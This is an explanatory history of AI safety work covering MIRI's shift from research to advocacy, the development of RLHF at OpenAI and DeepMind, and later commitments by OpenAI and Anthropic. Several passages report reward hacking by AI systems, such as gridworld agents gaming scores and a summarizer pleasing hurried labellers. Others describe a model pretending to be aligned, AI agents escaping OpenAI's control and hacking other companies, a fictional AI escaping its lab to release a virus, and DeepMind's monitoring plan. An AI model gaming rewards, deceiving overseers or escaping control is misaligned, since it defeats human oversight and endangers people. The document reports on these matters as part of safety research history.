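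The programme also changed whom MIRI hired. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, and MIRI had found few of them. MIRI now believed good software engineers from many backgrounds could speed up its research by building systems to test its ideas. The engineers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

MIRI kept most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried mainly that a theory of alignment might also help companies build AGI faster. MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether its discoveries would turn out like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, the two examples it gave. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, which makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory, however, became part of the basis of machine learning.

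Some MIRI researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. They had been avoiding whole areas of research because an idea there might be dangerous to publish. But MIRI expected privacy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate and get outside criticism, and harder for donors to judge its work.

Donors kept giving anyway. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, two and a half times its budget for 2016. The loss of outside criticism probably did more harm, because the programme was unusual enough to need it.

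The programme also suited long timelines better than short ones, because MIRI would have to find the new foundations, develop them into something useful and then persuade developers to adopt them. In 2018 it acknowledged that the new methods wouldn't be able to recognise cats in pictures any time soon, and that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's research would be useful mainly where it applied directly to deep learning.

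### "Largely failed"

In November 2018, nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. A year later, MIRI described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, it published Soares's verdict that the research had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020), by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares said the cause might be poor execution by MIRI, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the underlying theory. He didn't know which, though he still had some hope for the theory. The answer matters to anyone considering similar work, because a better team could fix poor execution but not a flawed theory. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because the work was private. MIRI's published scores don't help, because they left out research that it didn't expect to release soon.

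Soares also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he believed alignment to be. He therefore argued that it was better to give up and look for a project with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. If AGI had been fifty years away, the same results might well have justified continuing.

Some of the programme's staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to different experiments. GPT-3 had come out that May, but MIRI didn't turn to language models. Its research leaders were just as pessimistic about most approaches popular elsewhere. Individual staff considered a wider range of approaches. Evan Hubinger, for example, spent part of 2020 comparing eleven proposals for making advanced AI safe using techniques close to existing ones. MIRI also continued to publish some mathematics, including a framework for reasoning when the truth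 may not be among the possibilities considered.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a new plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he couldn't see hard work alone being enough.

### The turn to the public

Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023, announced its next strategy in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI had three objectives and expected to prioritize the first two over the third.

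- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands.
- Communications: explain the danger to a wide audience, mainly in support of the policy work.
- Research: continue some alignment research, and do research that supports the other two.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of MIRI's staff expected, which made it seem more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public had also taken the argument more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a *TIME* article that was the site's most-read page for a week. Two months later, the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. At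 a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

This response surprised MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it acceptable to worry openly about AGI before it was too late.

MIRI also polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years, and most answers were below ten. In his written statement for the Senate, Bourgon called alignment a problem that "humanity is nowhere near solving" and thought it might take generations of research. If both estimates are right, technical research has almost no chance of finishing in time, so anyone who accepts them has to look for a way to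 delay AGI.

Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop AI development later. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped that people would use the time gained by a delay to enhance human intelligence, and that smarter people would then solve alignment.

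A colleague disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the same post. The colleague supported a short push on policy and communications but thought MIRI had a greater comparative advantage in research. The colleague said MIRI could work on safety standards, including how regulators should measure whether a system is dangerous, and aim its arguments at scientific advisers and decision-makers in the laboratories. The colleague doubted there would be much regulatory success within one to three years.

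Governments had not agreed to an international halt by December 2026, so the doubt about one has proved right so far. MIRI adopted part of the colleague's proposal in 2024, when it set up a technical governance team to study questions such as how countries could check each other's use of AI chips. But the team's goal was a halt, whereas safety standards would normally allow development to continue. MIRI (2024) had stated this goal in its communications strategy, which aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

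### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training and don't design what goes on inside them. They conclude that a superintelligence made this way would end up with goals that nobody intended and would almost certainly kill everyone in pursuing them. In the middle of the book, they illustrate one way a disaster might happen with a story in which an AI escapes from its laboratory and eventually releases a virus.

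According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI was deliberately blunt because it believed that the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to someone who made the case without hedging. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. Reviewers were sharply divided. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) regarded the book as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom, but objected that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence.

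MIRI reported in a December 2025 fundraising post that several members of Congress had found the book valuable and that its conversations with policymakers were going better than a year before (MIRI, 2025). It added that it was too early to judge the book's impact. These are the impressions of an organization asking for donations, and the members of Congress may have praised the book out of politeness.

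The governance team worked on the terms governments would have to agree to. In November 2025 it released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping dangerous advances while preserving access to existing safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Members would track AI chips to check compliance.

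The draft gives officials something specific to discuss, which a general call for a halt doesn't. But enforcement may be harder than it looks, because a system's abilities don't come only from training. Reasoning models also improve when they use more computing power to answer each question, and a limit on training runs wouldn't stop that. In August 2026, MIRI's governance team published a project on this problem.

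### Who pays for it

MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund advocacy (MIRI, 2024). It had relied on earlier donations since its last fundraiser in 2019.

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million. It planned to spend around $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of reserves, so it set out to raise $6 million. Its median budget allocated $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, which was now mostly about governance.

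The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the $1.8 million. Two large gifts then solved MIRI's funding problem, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. MIRI aims its campaign at the general public but still depends on a few rich people. Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as the 350 or so fundraiser donors combined.

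### What MIRI was saying in 2026

In 2026, MIRI tried to reach people who were not especially interested in the risk of extinction from AI. *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that its readers will become more open to MIRI's argument about extinction. MIRI also called for the US government to lead a global halt to advanced AI development, in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*. Its governance team had compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

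MIRI used events from that summer in its advocacy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's control in May and were hacking other companies by July. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That autumn MIRI pointed to calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. It also published a memo collecting evidence that China was willing to negotiate, and warned in another that people might soon be unable to shut down a rogue agent by pulling the plug.

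In October, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. In 2017, by contrast, MIRI had thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI wouldn't exist by 2035. Soares also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence. Few supporters of AI regulation would go that far, but a halt that countries can break without consequences wouldn't achieve what MIRI wants.

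### Whether MIRI should have stayed with research

Some people who followed MIRI thought it was giving up what it did best. One reader of the 2024 strategy predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and succeed only in putting people off technical research. Another, in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, suspected that philosophical work could still produce unexpected and rapid progress, and worried that MIRI was too attached to its own framing of the problem and had concluded from its own failures that nobody else would succeed either. In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, a critic argued that a pause is useful only if somebody does something with the time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't fund that work.

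MIRI never entirely stopped supporting alignment research. A reply to the critic pointed out that it still sponsored some, and at the end of 2025 it was supporting a small amount in-house. MIRI's broader answer was that alignment research had gone far too slowly, at MIRI and everywhere else, and that few scientists were plainly telling policymakers this.

In 2018 MIRI had argued that its comparative advantage lay in research, not outreach. But comparative advantage depends on what others are doing, and MIRI believed then that most safety-motivated work was already outreach or field-building. By 2024 there were many more technical researchers, including large teams at the AI companies, and very few organizations prepared to call for a complete halt. By MIRI's own account, its main research programme had also failed, so it was giving up less than the objection implies.

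The critics have a stronger case when they say that MIRI generalized too far. Its failure was good evidence against one private programme built around an alternative to gradient descent, but much weaker evidence about research on language models, which MIRI had mostly left to others. MIRI had separate arguments against that research, but the 2020 failure does little to support them.

Another critic, robo (2024) in *robo's Shortform*, thought MIRI and its allies had turned to politics too late. robo complained that for a decade the field had responded to dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and that it was unprepared when the public proved receptive. robo said the field needed a plan for when 40% of people agreed with it. MIRI's draft treaty is such a plan, but MIRI produced it more than two years after the *TIME* article.

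It is still unclear how good MIRI is at advocacy. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a defender of the new plans admitted that they were hard to judge from MIRI's past, because MIRI had never tried anything like them except the book. Public concern grew a great deal in 2026, but the rogue agents and Coxon's resignation would have caused alarm without any campaign. Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. According to Gioino, Soares suggested organizing colleagues inside Anthropic instead, and later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

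## How safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind moved to language models

MIRI mostly left research on language models to others, and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of it. Neither team had planned this at first. In 2016 and 2017 they were writing about robots and game-playing programs that learn by trial and error. But one of their methods, which trains a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, also worked on text, so they already had a way to train language models when these became the most capable systems.

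### The cleaning robot

The best-known agenda of the period is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and included all three advisers behind Karnofsky's forecast. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought stories about superintelligence often led to vague speculation, so they chose problems that researchers could already experiment on. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot.

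- Side effects: the robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
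- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

Some of these problems are hard to solve. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalize the robot for any change in the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That works better, except in cases such as when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing might mean dropping it.

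Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to get worse as machines gained direct control over the world. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people had fairly little potential for harm. The early language models were systems of this kind.

### The gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind turned eight similar problems into nine small computer games. In each game, a program moves one square at a time on a grid of at most ten squares by ten and collects points. A second score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the designers actually wanted.

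In one game the program steers a boat round a track and gets three points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction. It can earn just as many points by moving back and forth over a single arrow, but the hidden score counts only progress round the track. In another the program waters tomatoes and gets points for every plant that looks watered, so it can also get points by putting a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered.

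Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs on the games. Both became good at collecting the visible points but did badly on the hidden score. The researchers had expected this because neither program had a way to distinguish the visible points from the hidden score. The games were useful mainly because they gave other researchers an exact version of each problem to work on.

None of the nine games covered scalable oversight, which the researchers found difficult to represent on a grid. It is hard to build a game this simple in which the supervisor struggles to judge the result. For example, anyone can see whether a boat is going round a track.

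### Learning from comparisons

The method later applied to language models came from a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define. Few people could write a formula that rewards a robot for doing a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. The method repeats four steps.

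1. The system acts, and software selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices.
4. The system trains by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour provides new clips.

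The reward model's scores correspond to probabilities. If it gives clip A a total score of *R*(A) and clip B a total of *R*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B)).

The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

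On eight simulated robot tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on a driving game, because people rewarded progress toward overtaking, but on another game it never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Human judgment was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

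When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the program had optimized that part. Replacing a hand-written score with a learned one therefore didn't eliminate reward hacking.

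### From robots to text

OpenAI's team moved the method to language in September 2019, eight months before GPT-3. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), they explained that because people often express complicated values in words, they saw learning from judgments about language as key to making reinforcement learning safe for real tasks. The team had seen GPT-2 and deliberately chose to work on language more than three years before ChatGPT forced most other organizations to think about language models.

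OpenAI researchers asked people to pick the best of four pieces of text written by a version of GPT-2, then used those choices to train a reward model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored highly, but subtracted a penalty when the text strayed too far from what the original GPT-2 would have written. Without the penalty, a model can drift into unnatural text that happens to score well. After 5,000 comparisons on a writing-style task, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time.

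The same paper's results on summarization were less encouraging. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy, but they didn't prefer them to the article's first three sentences. The model had probably learned to please hurried labellers. In one set of summaries, the paid labellers and the researchers agreed on the best of four only 46% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

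A year later the team gave labellers more detailed instructions and regular feedback, and used larger models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that people preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, were preferred 43% of the time. Longer summaries accounted for part of the improvement.

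OpenAI next trained GPT-3 on the wide range of requests its customers were sending. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers from the models. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given some examples of what to do. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

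The contractors' ratings are reasonable evidence that InstructGPT was more useful, since a separate group who hadn't helped train it had similar preferences. The ratings are weaker evidence that it was safe. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm, and when they asked for offensive text, its output was more offensive than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they weren't facing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but they thought existing models were worth working on because they could quickly find out what worked.

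OpenAI used InstructGPT's basic method for ChatGPT, so alignment research helped to make the product that set off the commercial race, an awkward result for a safety team. Other companies would probably have built a similar product without that research, though perhaps later. Researchers elsewhere were already training models on large collections of written instructions. But when OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, its contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly four times out of five.

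### Christiano's departure and the origin of METR

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, before InstructGPT came out. He had led its alignment research since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Amodei, Olah and others left around the same time and founded Anthropic. Leike had just arrived from DeepMind to lead the alignment team, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*.

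Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, and was at first its only researcher. He wanted to work on theory, and thought there was a good chance it would produce big improvements in alignment within a few years and that leading laboratories would adopt them. MIRI had announced the failure of its main research programme weeks before he left OpenAI. But he was more optimistic than MIRI, and his contacts in the laboratories gave him a better chance of getting his results used.

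ARC also began testing whether AI models had dangerous capabilities. According to TIME, OpenAI and Anthropic consulted ARC about whether to release their models. This project, ARC Evals, later became METR, according to METR's page on Christiano. Five years after Christiano set out to work on theory, METR's measurements at Anthropic led forecasters to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

### A plan with a deadline

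OpenAI's safety team had developed a method of training a system on people's judgments of its work, which succeeds only while people can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) therefore concluded that existing alignment techniques would not work on superintelligence, which the company thought could arrive that decade. In July 2023 the company set up a team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the problem within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

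The team's goal was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. Other AI systems would help people check its work. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years.

OpenAI's plan was unusually specific for AI safety, but its promise of computing power was vaguer than it sounded. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said nobody had explained whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after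 four.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Sutskever and Leike had just left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more.

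These sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

OpenAI said it was integrating the work more closely with its other research, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they wanted to learn from rigorous testing, and their approach emphasized models under development more than theories about future ones. There are good arguments for that approach, and InstructGPT was an example of it. But the approach doesn't explain why the team didn't get the computing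 power it had been publicly promised. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed with each other and with what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

More safety researchers had left by August, when Fortune (2024) listed eight. They included John Schulman, who co-wrote the cleaning-robot agenda, and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote all three papers that extended preference learning from GPT-2 to InstructGPT.

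OpenAI's team didn't last, but its four-year timeline still looks reasonable. The four years end in mid-2027, and the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year. If that forecast is right, OpenAI was one of the few organizations to plan for roughly the right amount of time. But its plan depended on continued support from executives who also had products to launch, and the announcement didn't commit them to any specific action if the work fell behind.

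### DeepMind's plan without a deadline

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is DeepMind's safety plan, written in part by three of the eight people who made the gridworlds. The team was highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive, so the plan sets no date, but they found it plausible by 2030. The system they had in mind would match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

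Because time might be short, they wanted an "anytime" approach, with measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training methods. They acknowledged that more theoretical research might provide stronger guarantees, but doubted it would be ready in time. They still thought agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, was worth funding as a long-term bet.

The plan makes four other assumptions about how AI will develop. It assumes that developers will keep using roughly the present methods and that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. It also assumes that AI may speed up AI research, and METR's 2026 findings suggest that this has begun. Finally, it assumes that abilities won't jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does too. The plan depends heavily on this last assumption, because gradual progress lets researchers test their methods on each generation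 of models and correct mistakes before the next. But if AI research speeds up enough, several generations could arrive within a year, leaving little time to correct mistakes. According to the plan, AI would then have to do more of the safety work itself.

DeepMind planned two defences against a model that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The first is to train the model well, with AI helping people judge its answers. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be a traitor. DeepMind would limit its access to other systems, and a monitoring program that needs little computing power would check its work and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.

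OpenAI had made an automated alignment researcher its main goal. Shah and colleagues saw automation as a way to speed up the work, and they put more effort into monitoring and security. Their approach is safer if nobody can yet check an automated researcher's results. But being able to adopt a plan at any time is useful only if its parts work, and they admitted that many problems were unsolved. For instance, research on what happens inside models couldn't yet show whether a model was only pretending to be aligned.

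### What happened to the cleaning robot's problems

Reward hacking continued almost unchanged after the move to language models. The model that copied sentences to please its labellers was doing much the same thing as the boat that went back and forth over one arrow. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits several of DeepMind's original games, including the boat and the tomatoes, with agents built on language models.

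Oversight became more important than it had been in 2016, and for a different reason. In the cleaning robot example from that year's "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", asking people about every stray phone would take too much of their time, but they would know the answer. By 2023, OpenAI was worried that people wouldn't be able to judge an AI's work however long they spent on it. This was the Superalignment team's main problem, and DeepMind's plan for training an aligned model starts with it.

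Safe exploration became much less urgent. A robot that learns by trial and error can electrocute itself or somebody else, but a language model that writes a bad answer during training does no damage. Shah and colleagues still discuss how much freedom a model should have to experiment, because a model with less freedom is less likely to discover ways of cheating. It may also miss creative solutions that its developers would have liked.

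The teams also paid less attention to damage to physical surroundings. DeepMind's 2025 plan leaves out "mistakes", meaning harm that an AI causes without realizing it, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering can make severe cases very unlikely. Unknowingly knocking over a vase would be such a mistake, so the plan excludes much of what the 2016 agenda covered.

However, side effects matter again now that language models do more than write answers. An agent with access to a company's computers can permanently delete records. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to check with the user before taking important, irreversible actions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests agents on a gridworld in which a box blocks the direct route. Pushing the box where nobody can move it back earns an agent 45 points but a hidden score of 35. Taking a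 longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both. The researchers also wrote versions of the gridworld problems that resemble work companies now give to agents, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. They don't tell the agents what is dangerous, so the agents have to learn from experience.

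## Promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in advance and later changed

OpenAI failed to keep or later changed several commitments, including the computing power it promised its Superalignment team. Since 2015 it had said publicly how it would behave if AI became profitable, dangerous or close to AGI. Anthropic later made its own promises, and both companies made theirs before they knew what keeping them would require.

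### OpenAI's founding terms

OpenAI's founders thought human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. They made OpenAI a non-profit so that it could concentrate on the good without having to repay investors. The Next Web reported at the launch that OpenAI would encourage researchers to share their work openly and would share its patents with the world. In the launch statement, which Conn reprinted, the founders said they wanted to distribute AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", which allowed exceptions for safety.

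The founders privately expected to need those exceptions. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding purpose.

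OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and Sutskever's helped its defence. But he wrote it years before the dispute, so it is better evidence of the founders' intentions than anything they said in 2024. The email also means that people who joined or supported OpenAI because of its openness didn't know its leaders considered openness temporary.

The founders also expected their $1 billion in pledges to fund much more than the money did. By December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, was telling his former colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

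### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI made its first formal revisions in its Charter, published in April 2018. OpenAI now expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. It also expected to need "substantial resources", and said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough.

The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

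The promise was unusual for a laboratory, but its purpose was sensible. If two careful developers are racing, each has a reason to cut corners, and merging their efforts removes that reason. The promise also didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, which suited an organization that called the timeline uncertain.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI acted on its plan to publish less when it announced GPT-2 but released only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

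In *Our principles* (2026), Altman called this a "misplaced worry". He also credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems so that society can get used to each one before the next arrives. OpenAI, which had once held a model back until it understood the risks, came to argue for releasing models in order to understand them.

OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release of GPT-2, because it had no product to sell and lost only nine months. It never released the parameters of GPT-3 and sold access to the model instead. Selling access made misuse easier to stop, but it also made money, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

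### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI changed its financial terms in March 2019 by setting up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investment. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI said then that computing power took a lot of capital, and that it would license some of its technology to Microsoft rather than build a product, because building one would mean "changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over three years later.

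In February 2023 OpenAI still named the Charter's promise to assist a rival and the cap on returns as checks on its own incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation kept formal control because it still appoints the company's directors.

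Under another safeguard, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had done so, which would have given people outside the company the final word. According to Willison, the clause appeared to end about six months later, on 27 April 2026.

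OpenAI's removal of its profit cap was a much bigger change than the rewording of its mission statement, which some coverage overstated. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) emphasized that the company had removed the word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) showed that this happened in the filing for 2024, where OpenAI cut its mission to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter had stated the mission in almost exactly those words since 2018.

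### Whether OpenAI should be helping a rival

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking its promise to assist another project, and it has not published a test for when to do so beyond the example in the Charter.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, and Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which was 14 months away. OpenAI's Charter allows two years, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. These forecasts aren't about Anthropic alone, but they are close enough to the Charter's trigger that OpenAI can't dismiss as hypothetical the question of whether it has been met.

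OpenAI could still easily avoid acting by saying that Anthropic's values were wrong, that Anthropic wasn't close to building AGI, or that OpenAI was closer. The Charter doesn't name anyone else who could decide.

Altman's principles of April 2026 don't mention assisting a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not withdrawn it. Instead of making a specific commitment, Altman said he expected "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but didn't explain why this promise was missing.

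### Anthropic's founding

The people who founded Anthropic in 2021 kept OpenAI's belief that a safety-minded laboratory had to be at the frontier, but they left OpenAI to run one themselves. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to take people he trusted and pursue his own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's theory of change, which he called a "race to the top". If Anthropic built AI carefully and still succeeded commercially, competitors would copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

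Amodei acknowledged that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up everybody else. That acceleration may have been large. The generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had promised to assist a rival in order to prevent a race between careful developers, but within three years some of its own staff had left to found Anthropic, which became its competitor in such a race.

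### The scaling policy

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which Anthropic describes as the first of its kind. It had three parts.

1. Anthropic would regularly test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
2. Each capability threshold came with required safeguards, including protection against theft of the model and measures to stop people misusing it.
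3. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

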